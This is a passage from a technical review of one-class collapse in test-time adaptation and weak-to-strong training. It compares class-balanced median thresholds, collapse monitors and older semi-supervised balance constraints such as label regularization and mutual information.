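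The risk of collapse also depends on the type of normalization. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* compares networks with batch normalization, which rescales features using averages over the batch, and networks that normalize each image separately. On shuffled images with severe noise, Tent improved the network with batch normalization but collapsed on one that normalized each image separately. When images arrived sorted by class, the network with batch normalization reached only 2.1% accuracy with Tent, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. A plausible reason is that subtracting the batch average cancels a shift that moves every image the same way, but removes useful information when all the images belong to one class. Language models generally normalize each example separately, so they lack this protection.

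### Competing explanations

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* attributes collapse to unreliable examples that produce large gradients. During a collapse, the gradient grew suddenly and then shrank almost to zero, while in a successful run its size stayed steady. The paper's method, SAR, skips examples with high entropy and searches for a flat region of the loss, where a bad update does less damage. With images sorted by class, skipping these examples raised average accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7%, and adding the search for flat regions raised it to 37.0%. The unadapted network scored 30.6%.

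If large gradients cause collapse, training without the examples that produce them should prevent it. Nielen and colleagues ranked examples by gradient size before adaptation and trained separately on each part of the ranking. Accuracy was about the same for every part, both in settings that collapsed and in settings that didn't. They conclude that large gradients are an effect of collapse. Their test can't rule out that some examples' gradients become harmful only later in training, but it is evidence against removing the examples with the largest gradients at the start.

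They also suggest that filtering can help because high-entropy examples lie near the boundary, where many of the misplaced ones are. If so, filtering should fail when the model is already confident about its misplaced examples. SAR's results in fog fit that prediction, since accuracy was 2.6% without the filter and 2.4% with it. Adding the search for flat regions raised accuracy to 49.3%, which the skew account doesn't explain.

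Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the objective, because a model can lower the loss by inflating its logits or aligning them with a dominant class. Their method, ZeroSiam, adds a small trainable layer before the classifier and makes two predictions for each image, one with the layer and one without. Training lowers the entropy of the first and penalizes differences between the two. The loss would still be zero if both predictions confidently gave the same class for every image, so the protection must come from the path training takes.

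On this view, blocking the shortcuts should work even when the examples are unreliable. Chen and colleagues adapted models using only images that the original model had misclassified, then tested them on the full dataset. Average accuracy was 29.0% without adaptation, 21.7% with Tent, 33.8% with SAR and 52.0% with ZeroSiam. Wrong predictions therefore don't have to lead to collapse, so unreliable examples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

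Of the two shortcuts, alignment with a dominant class explains collapse better than inflation does. Inflation alone can't produce a one-class model, because it doesn't change which class the model predicts. Press and colleagues also found that weights grew noticeably only after accuracy had collapsed. Alignment is close to the skew that Nielen and colleagues measured.

Han and colleagues emphasize that a collapsed model's predictions no longer depend on the image. Their method, REM, hides 10% and then 20% of an image, choosing the parts most likely to contain the object. One part of the loss pulls the predictions for heavily masked images towards those for less masked ones. The other requires entropy to be lower when more of the object is visible. REM's error averaged 39.2% over the 15 corruptions, compared with 51.0% for Tent and 55.8% without adaptation.

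Unlike the others, this account predicts that hiding the object should change a model's output less and less as the model collapses. Measuring that change could help distinguish collapse from genuinely skewed data, because a working model should become less certain without the object even if nearly every image belongs to one class. Han and colleagues used masking for training but did not test it as a way to detect collapse.

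### Warning signs without true labels

Very low entropy is the simplest sign of collapse to monitor. SAR restores the original weights when a running average of entropy falls below a set value. With a vision transformer, this raised accuracy on images with snow from 19.7% to 49.1% and on images with frost from 22.1% to 48.3%. It didn't catch every failure, and another network stayed at 9.2% on images with elastic distortion, half its accuracy without adaptation. Low entropy can also be a false alarm, since a model that has adapted well is confident too.

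In weak-to-strong training, a check for near-zero entropy could miss a complete collapse, because the weak labels keep a collapsed student from becoming fully confident. At α = 0.75, with hard and evenly split weak labels, the collapsed student's average entropy is still 0.28.

A histogram of predicted classes measures the skew more directly. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* averages the logits over each batch, converts them to probabilities, and measures how concentrated the probabilities are. The method resets part of the model when the concentration exceeds its running average. On the hardest version of the long image stream, concentration and accuracy had a correlation of magnitude 0.88.

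Histograms give false alarms when the true proportions change, most obviously when data arrive sorted by class. Small batches also make them noisy. In batches of 32 from balanced two-class data, the share of class 1 has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points even for a perfect classifier, so one batch with 65% of predictions in one class is weak evidence of collapse. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise but delays the alarm, and a running average can follow a slow drift without ever triggering an alarm. Histograms also miss failures in which predictions stay balanced while accuracy falls, as in the two-dimensional example.

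Bar and colleagues rank the entropy of each new prediction against the entropies the original model produced on the original data. The rank, u, lies between 0 and 1 and should average 0.5 if nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + ε(u − 0.5), where ε is a bet, chosen in advance, on whether u will be high or low. If confidence rises so much that u is always 0.05, a bet of −1 multiplies the score by 1.45 each time, and after ten examples it exceeds 40. If nothing has changed, an alarm set at 40 has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever going off. The alarm detects a change in confidence, which may be harmless, and it needs unlabeled examples of the original data.

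In weak-to-strong training, comparing the student's predictions with the weak labels gives further evidence of whether it is collapsing. If the classes are balanced and the supervisor makes equally many mistakes in each direction, a student that corrects those mistakes will change about as many 0s to 1s as 1s to 0s, while a student collapsing to class 1 will mostly change 0s to 1s. The comparison misleads if the supervisor favors class 0, because genuine corrections would then also mostly change 0s to 1s.

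## Hardening predictions at a class-balanced threshold

A monitor can detect a skew only after the student has developed one. Burns and colleagues intervened earlier, by keeping the skew out of the student's pseudo-labels. They hardened predictions at a new threshold for each batch, rather than at 0.5, so that half of the pseudo-labels were always 1 and half were always 0.

### The procedure

Training on a batch goes as follows:

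1. Compute the student's predicted probability of class 1 for every example.
2. Sort the predictions and place the threshold t between the two middle ones, so that exactly half lie above it.
3. Give the examples above t a pseudo-label of 1 and the rest a pseudo-label of 0.
4. Mix each pseudo-label with the weak label, using the weights α and 1 − α, to get the example's target.
5. Update the student towards the targets, treating them as constants.

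Suppose a student leans towards class 1, and its predictions on a batch of eight examples all exceed 0.5. The weak labels average 0.5, and α is 0.75. The median threshold is 0.84, halfway between the fourth and fifth predictions.

| Student's prediction | Weak label | Target with a threshold of 0.5 | Target with the median threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0.94 | 0.7 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
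| 0.91 | 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.150 |
| 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| **Average: 0.81** | **0.50** | **0.875** | **0.50** |

With a threshold of 0.5, all eight pseudo-labels are 1. The average target is higher than the student's average prediction, so training pushes predictions further towards class 1. With the median threshold, the top four targets stay the same and the bottom four fall to 0.15 or less, so training pulls the average prediction down towards 0.5.

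This intervention can override the predictions of both models. The student gives the fifth example a probability of 0.80 for class 1 and the supervisor gives it 0.6, but its target is 0.15 because four other examples in the batch ranked higher.

### What the threshold removes and what it keeps

Under a fixed threshold, collapse is stable because a collapsed student gives every example the same pseudo-label and then trains on it. A median threshold makes this impossible unless predictions are exactly tied. If α is above 0.5, half of the targets in every batch favor class 1 and half favor class 0. The average target is

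(1 − α)·(mean weak label) + α/2

At α = 0.75, this lies between 0.375 and 0.625, even if the supervisor gives the same answer to every question.

The median threshold also penalizes collapse. If a student predicts roughly 0.99 for every input, its average confidence loss is about 0.01 with a fixed threshold and 2.31 with the median threshold. The best constant prediction under the median threshold is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. A student that confidently separates the top half of the batch from the bottom half has a loss near zero.

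The median threshold also breaks the feedback loop in which examples cross the 0.5 boundary and then push others across. If training adds the same amount to every logit, the threshold moves with the predictions and the pseudo-labels don't change. For example, adding 10 to logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2 puts every input in class 1 under a fixed threshold, but the median still splits them two and two. In the batch of eight, if training could only shift all the logits by the same amount, it would settle after lowering them by about 1.7, with the top four predictions above 0.5 and the bottom four below it.

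The pseudo-labels therefore depend only on the student's ranking of the examples. This works well for a student that ranks correct answers above wrong ones but has its boundary in the wrong place, as Nielen and colleagues' hospital classifiers mostly did.

Balancing does not correct a wrong ranking. A student that ranks every wrong answer above every correct one gets pseudo-labels that are perfectly balanced and all wrong, and one that ranks answers by length gets pseudo-labels that train it to classify answers by length. A batch of 32 has roughly 601 million balanced labelings, and thresholding selects the one that matches the student's current ranking. Only the weak labels provide evidence about whether that ranking is right.

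EleutherAI raises a similar concern about a related method, in which a trained student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy of the model trains on the new labels. EleutherAI expects that, after many rounds, the student will converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task. In its tests, two rounds of relabeling brought no consistent improvement.

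### Three implementations

Researchers have implemented the threshold in at least three ways.

| Implementation | Share of pseudo-labels in class 1 | Predictions that determine the threshold | Final α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns and colleagues, paper | Exactly half | Current batch of 32 | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for others |
| Burns and colleagues, released code | The mean weak label in the batch | Current batch, 32 by default | 0.5 |
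| EleutherAI | About half | The 32 most recent | 0.5 |

The paper uses one half because the datasets are balanced. A footnote adds that, with unbalanced data or more than two classes, the share should come from the weak model's predictions. The code that Burns and colleagues released takes this approach for two-class tasks too. It works with p₀, the student's probability of class 0, and its threshold lines amount to:

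- q = the batch average of the weak labels for class 1
- t₀ = the q-quantile of p₀ over the batch
- pseudo-label = 1 if p₀ < t₀, and 0 otherwise

If the weak labels average 0.4, then t₀ is the value that about 40% of the class-0 probabilities fall below. The student assigns these examples the highest class-1 probabilities, and they get a pseudo-label of 1. In the batch of eight, the weak labels average 0.5, so the code and the paper's rule produce the same pseudo-labels. If the weak labels averaged 0.75, the code would put six examples in class 1, while the paper's rule would still put four in class 1.

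The code's protection against collapse therefore depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor's weak labels are skewed toward one class, the pseudo-labels are too. If every weak label is exactly 0, every pseudo-label is 0.

Ties also go to class 0. The code initializes the student's output layer to zero, so every initial prediction is 0.5, every example ties, and every pseudo-label is 0. This does no harm because the pseudo-labels have zero weight on the first step.

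When the warm-up ends, a tenth of the way through training, the weight on the pseudo-labels jumps from 0.05 to 0.5. For an example with a weak label of 0.3 and a pseudo-label of 1, the target goes from 0.335 to 0.65 in one step, which switches its class. The threshold therefore has almost no influence during the warm-up, and when it ends, the student's ranking at that moment determines half of every target.

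Both versions need the whole batch to set a threshold. The released code runs examples through the model in small groups but keeps all the outputs until the batch is complete, which takes memory. EleutherAI processed one example at a time and added up the gradients from 32 examples before each update. It compared each prediction with the median of the most recent 32 predictions, presumably because it never had a full batch to sort.

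A rolling median doesn't guarantee an even split within each batch, because the window mixes predictions from before and after the last update. If an update raised every new prediction above all the old ones, at least the first 16 examples in the next batch would get a pseudo-label of 1. The old predictions would all leave the window after 32 examples. Fine-tuning updates are usually small, so the share of examples labeled 1 probably stays close to half.

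### Chance variation between batches

Even when a dataset is evenly split between two classes, only about 14% of random batches of 32 contain exactly 16 examples of each. Suppose a batch has 20 examples from class 1 and the student ranks all of them above the other 12. The median threshold gives a pseudo-label of 1 to only the top 16, so the remaining four class-1 examples are wrongly labeled 0.

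In general, if k of the 32 examples belong to class 1, a perfect ranker gets |k − 16| wrong pseudo-labels. Averaging over the chance variation in k gives an expected error rate, for an even batch size n, of

C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹ ≈ 1/√(2πn)

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the batch.

| Batch size | Wrong pseudo-labels with a perfect ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 8 | 13.7% |
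| 32 | 7.0% |
| 128 | 3.5% |
| 512 | 1.8% |

At the batch size Burns and colleagues used, about 7% of the pseudo-labels would therefore be wrong even if the student ranked every example perfectly. Halving this error rate requires a batch four times as large.

These errors fall on examples near the middle of the ranking, and they depend on which other examples are in the batch. An example that ranks above 55% of the dataset gets a pseudo-label of 1 in about 71% of random batches of 32. This rises to about 87% for an example that ranks above 60%, and to 99% for one that ranks above 70%. Over many passes through the data, this would have a similar effect to giving the middle examples soft labels. But Burns and colleagues trained for only two passes, so a middle example could easily get the wrong pseudo-label both times.

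The mean weak label can reduce this error because it partly tracks how many class-1 examples a batch contains. How much it helps depends on whether the weak labels are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the examples labeled 0.7 belong to class 1, and on how confident they are. If calibrated labels are evenly divided between 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect ranker's error rate falls from 7% to about 4%. With labels of 0.7 and 0.3, it falls only to about 6.5%. Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels were typically well calibrated.

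Hard weak labels are riskier. If the supervisor makes equally many mistakes in each direction, the fraction of examples it labels class 1 is a better estimate of the batch's class balance than one half only when its accuracy exceeds about 75%. Below that, its mistakes add more noise than random variation in the batch's composition does.

A lower α limits the damage from each wrong pseudo-label. Suppose the weak label is 0.8 and the pseudo-label is wrongly 0. The target is 0.2 at α = 0.75, which favors the wrong class, but 0.64 at α = 0.2, which still favors the right one. Researchers who had to train with small batches chose α = 0.2 to limit this kind of instability.

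Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that doesn't depend on the batch. To get the target, it multiplies the student's probability for each class by the supervisor's, then rescales the products to add up to 1. This is equivalent to adding their logits. With two classes, if the student gives one a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3, its target is 0.63.

Under this product loss, every step moves the student towards the class that the supervisor favors. Collapse is therefore unstable, but the student escapes it slowly. For example, if the student predicts 0.99 and the weak label is 0.3, the target is still 0.977. Correct disagreements with the supervisor are also unstable, which is a drawback. In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat plain training on weak labels but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

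### Near-tied predictions

The median threshold splits a batch in half even if the student's predictions are almost identical. If every prediction lies between 0.970 and 0.971, half of the examples still get a pseudo-label of 0. If the order of the predictions is also unrelated to the true classes, about half of all the pseudo-labels are wrong. With α = 0.75 and a weak label of 0.9, an example's target is 0.975 if its prediction is just above the threshold and 0.225 if it is just below.

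The result depends on whether the order is stable. If it changes randomly from step to step, each example gets both pseudo-labels equally often. An example with a weak label of 0.9 then has an average target of 0.6, and one with a weak label of 0.1 has an average of 0.4. The pseudo-labels cancel out, so the student learns a less confident version of the weak labels. This would move a collapsed student back towards predicting both classes.

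If the order is stable, training reinforces it. Tiny differences between predictions often reflect something about the inputs, such as their length, and a network can learn to amplify them. The released code makes a stable order more likely by turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. The student could then avoid collapsing to one class by learning a balanced but irrelevant distinction.

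A warm-up reduces this risk because the weak labels can spread the predictions out before the pseudo-labels carry much weight. The warm-up helps less if the student collapses later in training, when most of each target already comes from the student's own ranking.

No threshold can separate predictions that are exactly tied. If a student gives every input exactly the same prediction, the released code assigns every input a pseudo-label of 0. This would push the student out of a collapse to class 1 but reinforce a collapse to class 0.

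### Training at the median and testing at 0.5

During training, the threshold moves with the student's predictions. At test time, the released code picks the class with the higher probability, which is equivalent to a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the top four examples in the batch of eight belong to class 1 and the bottom four to class 0, the median threshold labels all eight correctly. The test rule puts them all in class 1, because their probabilities are all above 0.5, for 50% accuracy.

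Training closes this gap as the student fits its targets. At α = 0.75, the targets are at least 0.75 for the top half of each batch and at most 0.25 for the bottom half, so a student that fits them reasonably well also separates the halves at 0.5. At α = 0.5, a confident weak label that contradicts the pseudo-label leaves the target close to 0.5, so a small fitting error can change the student's answer. The gap may also remain if training stops early.

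Using the median at test time would avoid the mismatch, but it would also assume that the test set is evenly split.

EleutherAI measured performance with ROC-AUC, which depends only on how predictions are ranked, so it is unaffected by a misplaced boundary and can't detect one-class collapse. A student whose predictions all lie between 0.97 and 0.99 could still get a perfect score. EleutherAI's replication therefore tests whether the confidence loss improves the student's ranking, but not whether the median threshold prevents collapse.

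### Evidence on the balancing step

Burns and colleagues describe the effect of balancing only qualitatively. It made little or no difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it improved results significantly in a few settings. Their negative results without balancing, or on highly imbalanced data, appear in their discussion of the two simpler confidence losses, so it is unclear how far those results apply to the main loss.

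These findings are consistent with each other if collapse is uncommon but severe. Balancing would then make no difference in most runs and a large difference in a few. But the experiments had other protections against collapse, which could hide some of balancing's benefit. Every example had a weak label, and the warm-up gave the student time to learn from those labels first.

Early stopping may also have protected against collapse. Burns and colleagues chose when to stop training by how often the student agreed with the weak labels on held-out examples. A collapsed student would agree with only about half of a balanced set of weak labels, so this rule would tend to select a checkpoint from before the collapse. EleutherAI also used weak labels to decide when to stop, but measured ROC-AUC, which could miss a collapse.

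The datasets also favored the method, because Burns and colleagues balanced any dataset in which one class exceeded 55%. The assumption of an even split was therefore never far wrong. In batches of 32, a perfect ranker's error rate is 7.0% when the classes are evenly split and about 8.1% when one class has a 55% share. The main results therefore show how the threshold performs when its assumption nearly holds.

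A direct test of balancing would keep the hardened loss and change only the threshold, from 0.5 to the median. EleutherAI ran similar experiments. It fine-tuned its models on 25 datasets for three epochs, updating only a small set of added parameters, and excluded four datasets on which every model had a ROC-AUC above 0.999. On the other 21, there was only weak evidence that the hardened loss with a rolling median helped, and even a rank-based test of the differences gave a p-value of .079.

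EleutherAI also tried the entropy version of the loss, which has no threshold, and a variant that trained the student only on examples it was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. Only the hardened loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of balancing because the entropy version removes both the hardening and the balanced threshold.

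Later work has used the full confidence loss as a baseline. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with plain cross-entropy on 17 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student. The confidence loss had higher accuracy in 11.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Confidence loss ahead | Range of differences (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
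| Preferences for harmless replies | 6 | 1 | −0.38 to +0.63 |
| Preferences for helpful replies | 6 | 6 | +0.04 to +1.70 |
| Amazon product reviews | 3 | 3 | +0.30 to +0.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2 | 1 | −0.01 to +1.38 |

Even these modest gains may be overstated, because Xu and colleagues reported the best of six settings for the confidence loss (two maximum weights, each with three warm-up lengths). They say the warm-up needs careful tuning.

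Their description of the threshold also differs from the original method. They set t so that half of the batch lies above it, but describe it as a confidence filter that hardens only sufficiently confident predictions. The original method hardens every prediction and uses t to determine which class each example gets. The lowest-ranked example in a batch gets a pseudo-label of 0 even if the student gave class 1 a probability of 0.9.

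If the procedure worked as a filter, it would not prevent one-class collapse, even though half of the batch would still lie above t. In the batch of eight, the top four predictions would become 1 and the bottom four would stay at 0.80, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.58. All of the student's contributions to the targets would then favor class 1, and their average would be 0.84 instead of 0.5.

The write-up also probably contains a notation error. Its formula puts the weight β on the weak labels and has β rise from zero, so the student would begin by training only on its own pseudo-labels. This reverses the original warm-up, so the description may not match the code that produced the results.

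Burns and colleagues did test a real confidence filter, based on the supervisor's confidence. They trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once their accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

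## Constraints on the average prediction

A class-balanced threshold requires half of the pseudo-labels in a batch to be 1, whichever examples those are. Such batch-wide constraints are much older than the weak-to-strong experiments. Researchers developed several of them to train classifiers on a few labeled examples and a large unlabeled set, where collapse is a constant risk. Some methods fix the share of hard labels in each class. Others constrain only the average prediction, which a useless classifier can satisfy by predicting the target average for every example.

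### A fixed share of positive labels

A support vector machine gives each input a score, o = w·x + b, and assigns it to class 1 if the score is positive. Training fits a boundary with a wide margin, so that few examples have scores near zero. Joachims (1999), in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*, used a version that also learns from unlabeled examples by solving for their labels together with the boundary.

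As Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008), in *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, show, this amounts to adding a loss of max(0, 1 − |o|)² for each unlabeled example. The loss is zero for any score above 1 or below −1, so it is another confidence loss. A boundary that leaves all the unlabeled examples far away on one side satisfies it completely. They credit Joachims with the rule that prevents this:

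(1/u)·Σ yᵢ = r

Here u is the number of unlabeled examples, yᵢ is the label (0 or 1) that example i receives, and r is a share that the user sets in advance and estimates from the labeled examples or from background knowledge.

Joachims's algorithm first trains on the labeled examples alone, ranks the unlabeled ones by score, and assigns the top fraction r to class 1. This is a class-balanced threshold applied to the whole unlabeled set at once. The algorithm then swaps the labels of two unlabeled examples, one from each class, whenever this lowers the loss, which keeps the fraction in class 1 at r. It retrains after each swap. The weight on the unlabeled examples starts at a hundred-thousandth of its final value and grows in steps, much like the warm-up in weak-to-strong training.

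### Rescaling after training

Imbalance can also appear without a confidence loss. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) links examples in a graph according to their similarity. Labeled examples keep their values of 0 or 1, and each unlabeled example's value f is the weighted average of its neighbors' values. Assigning class 1 whenever f > 0.5 tended to produce severely unbalanced results on real data, where the classes overlap and the graph reflects them only roughly.

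Their remedy, class mass normalization, rescales the two classes before comparing them. If q is the desired share of class 1, an example goes to class 1 when

q·f / Σf > (1 − q)·(1 − f) / Σ(1 − f)

where the sums run over all unlabeled examples. If q is 0.5, this simplifies to f > m, where m is the average of f, so the method moves the threshold from 0.5 to the average prediction. In the earlier batch of eight, where every prediction exceeded 0.5, the average is 0.81 and the top four go to class 1, as they did with the median. The two rules can disagree, though. Predictions of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.425, which puts only one example in class 1. Class mass normalization therefore corrects for a skew without guaranteeing the share q.

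It also acts only on finished predictions, so it would not stop training with a confidence loss from creating the skew. It could still help if the student's ranking is good but its decision boundary is misplaced.

### Matching the average prediction to a prior

Label regularization, the method of Mann and McCallum, brings the class prior into training. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the labeled examples:

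λ·KL(p̃ ‖ p̄) = λ·Σₖ p̃ₖ·ln(p̃ₖ / p̄ₖ)

The prior gives class k a probability of p̃ₖ, and p̄ₖ is the model's average prediction for that class over the unlabeled data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. With an even prior over two classes and an average prediction of 0.99 for one of them, the divergence is 1.61, and it grows without limit as that average approaches 1. Mann and McCallum set λ to ten times the number of labeled examples and found that it didn't need tuning.

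The penalty depends only on the average prediction, so it allows the useless solution described earlier, in which the model predicts the prior for every example.

In *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, Mann and McCallum (2010) considered matching the share of examples for which each class is the top prediction, which would exclude a constant prediction equal to the prior. They rejected the idea because those shares change in jumps, so gradient descent can't be used to match them. Instead, they sharpened the predictions by dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.1 in tasks with more than two classes. (The 2007 version prints 10, which would flatten them.) A constant prediction of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 then becomes roughly 0.97, 0.03 and 0, which no longer matches the prior. A model could undo the sharpening by shrinking its logits tenfold,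 so this method discourages the constant solution but doesn't rule it out.

A confidence term addresses flat predictions more directly by penalizing them. Chapelle and colleagues describe a training method that shows this effect. It replaces the unknown labels with probabilities whose average must equal r. Training begins with a strong reward for uncertainty, which makes every probability equal r. As the reward shrinks, the probabilities move towards 0 or 1 while their average stays at r.

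Mann and McCallum tried adding entropy minimization to label regularization. In protein structure prediction with 1,000 labeled examples, accuracy was 65.4% with the labels alone, 58.3% with entropy minimization, 65.4% with label regularization and 66.3% with both. Entropy minimization therefore lowered accuracy on its own but raised it slightly when combined with the average constraint. On most of their other datasets, however, adding entropy minimization to label regularization either did not help or lowered accuracy.

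### Mutual information

A single quantity can reward confidence and balance together. Compare each input's prediction p(x) with the average prediction p̄, using the divergence above, and average the result over all inputs:

I = average of Σₖ pₖ(x)·ln(pₖ(x) / p̄ₖ)

This is the mutual information between the input and the predicted class, or how much knowing the input reveals about the prediction. Splitting the logarithm gives two parts. The average of Σ pₖ(x)·ln pₖ(x) is minus the average entropy. In the other part, ln p̄ₖ is the same for every input, so averaging pₖ(x) just gives p̄ₖ, and what remains is the entropy of the average prediction. So

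I = H(p̄) − average of H(p(x))

Bridle and colleagues derived this objective to train classifiers without labels. Three binary cases show how it works, with all values in nats:

| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 for every input | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every input | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 for half, 0.01 for half | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

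Mutual information is never negative, so both one-class collapse and constant uncertainty receive the worst possible score.

Maximizing mutual information counteracts a growing skew through its gradient. Entropy minimization changes the logit z of an example with prediction p in proportion to p(1 − p)·z. With mutual information, the change is proportional to p(1 − p)·(z − z̄), where z̄ is the logit of the average prediction, so the logit rises only if the example's prediction is above average.

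In the earlier calculation with six logits of 1 and four of −1, this cuts the initial average push from 0.039 to 0.003, and training stops once it has added about 0.06 to every logit.

This makes the mutual information objective better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. If every prediction is 0.99, then z equals z̄ everywhere and the objective's gradient is zero. Label regularization with an even prior still has a large gradient in that state, with a slope of 0.49 for a shift in all the logits. In practice, small differences between predictions would let mutual information separate them again, but slowly and based on whatever those differences happened to be.

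*Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona, 2010) added a penalty on complex boundaries to the mutual information objective. On a small dataset with three clusters, minimizing entropy alone removed boundaries and merged classes, while maximizing mutual information alone broke the data into too many pieces. With the penalty, a model that started with 50 available classes ended up using three.

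A decade later, Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, used the objective to adapt image classifiers to new kinds of images. Their method, SHOT, keeps the final classification layer fixed and retrains the layers that produce its features. They tested the two entropy terms separately, which gives a much cleaner comparison than the weak-to-strong experiments offer:

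| Dataset | Without adaptation | Average entropy only | Both terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office (31 classes) | 79.3% | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| Office-Home (65 classes) | 60.2% | 55.5% | 70.5% |
| VisDA-C (12 classes, synthetic to real images) | 46.6% | 63.3% | 80.4% |

Adding the balance term raised accuracy on all three datasets, by between 4 and 17 percentage points. On Office-Home, entropy minimization alone did worse than no adaptation, but with the balance term it did better. A partial collapse would explain the initial drop, although accuracy figures can't confirm it. These students had no labels for the new images, so the balance term probably helped more than it would alongside weak labels.

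### Replacing the preference for equal classes

Maximizing mutual information favors classes of equal size, even when the true classes are unequal. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to class 1, and a two-class classifier correctly gives those inputs a 0.99 probability of class 1 and the rest 0.01. Its mutual information is 0.29 nats, less than half the 0.64 nats it would get by dividing the inputs evenly between the classes with the same confidence.

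Gomes and colleagues make the preference explicit with the identity H(p̄) = ln K − KL(p̄ ‖ U), where K is the number of classes and U gives them all equal probability. Maximizing the entropy of the average is therefore the same as pulling the average towards U. To use a known prior D, they replace U with D, so that training minimizes

average entropy + KL(p̄ ‖ D)

| Predictions | Cost with an even prior | Cost with a prior of 0.9 |
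| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 for every input | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 for half, 0.01 for half | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 for 90%, 0.01 for 10% | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Using the known prior gives the correct classifier the lowest loss of the three, but it also greatly reduces the loss for collapse to the common class. A model that always predicts class 1 with certainty has a loss of 0.69 with an even prior and only 0.11 with a prior of 0.9. A classifier that matched the 0.9 prior exactly but put 97% of its probability on its chosen class would have a loss of 0.13, so minimizing this objective would favor total collapse.

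Mann and McCallum's label regularization puts the prior first in the divergence, so the penalty becomes infinite when the model never predicts a class that the prior includes. If this divergence is added to the average entropy with the same weight, the best constant prediction has a loss of about 0.18, which is higher than the 97% classifier's loss. Label regularization therefore protects a rare class more than the adjusted mutual-information objective does. Neither method helps if the supplied prior is badly wrong.

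### Hard constraints and penalties

A hard constraint holds regardless of the other terms in the loss, whereas those terms can outweigh a penalty. The balance term in mutual information has just enough weight to ensure that a collapsed model never has a lower loss than another solution. With half that weight, a collapsed model that is certain of its answers has a loss of 0.35, which is lower than the 0.50 of a balanced two-class classifier that gives one class a probability of 0.8 on half of the inputs and 0.2 on the rest.

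The flexibility of a penalty is useful when a batch is uneven by chance. In the earlier batch of 32 with 20 examples from class 1, the median threshold mislabeled four of the 20. If the student classifies the whole batch correctly with near-certainty, the imbalance adds about 0.03 to the mutual information loss. Shifting any one of the 20 predictions toward class 0 would at first raise the loss, because uncertainty would increase by more than balance improved, so the correct predictions can stay as they are.

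Hard constraints are also difficult to combine with gradient descent, for the reason Mann and McCallum gave. Chapelle and colleagues describe a workaround for support vector machines, which requires the average score of the unlabeled examples to equal 2r − 1. This is easy to enforce by centering the unlabeled examples on zero and fixing b at 2r − 1. But constraining the average score only loosely controls the share of examples in each class. With r = 0.5, one score of 31 and 31 scores of −1 satisfy the constraint, although 97% of the examples are in the same class. To compare methods fairly, Chapelle and colleagues had to adjust the required average repeatedly until the share of labels in each class was correct.

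Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an average prediction of 0.5 limits how imbalanced confident predictions can be. If all predictions are close to 0 or 1, their average nearly equals the share of examples assigned to class 1. The confidence term therefore makes the penalty on the average act more like a constraint on the predicted labels.

### Balanced labelings along the wrong distinction

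None of these conditions identifies the right classes. In a 1992 paper, Bridle and colleagues trained a ten-class model on 30 points drawn from a single round cloud, which has no natural groups. The model divided the space into regions with roughly equal numbers of points and grew more confident during training. A high score for confidence and balance therefore doesn't show that the classes exist in the data.

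The objective can also miss obvious groups. Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025), in *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information*, give an example with three clusters of points and a model that stores a separate set of class probabilities for each point. Maximizing mutual information produces three groups that cut across the clusters, because nothing makes a point's class depend on its position. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) traces the problem to the objective's two entropies, which can reward spreading examples evenly over the classes regardless of how close the examples are to each other. A variant that accounts for distances between points recovers the clusters in the tutorial's example. A neural network's shared parameters lead to similar predictions for similar inputs to some extent, but the groups may still reflect the wrong property.

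Exact balance and a few true labels don't solve this either. Chapelle and colleagues tested several algorithms on two interlocking crescents of points, with one labeled example in each, and set r to the true class share. An exhaustive search found the best solution to the training objective, and that solution classified every point correctly. The six practical algorithms had error rates between 11% and 69%. Joachims's algorithm did worst. Its labeling had exactly the right proportions but was less accurate than guessing. The objective was sound, but the algorithms stopped at poor solutions that small changes could not improve.

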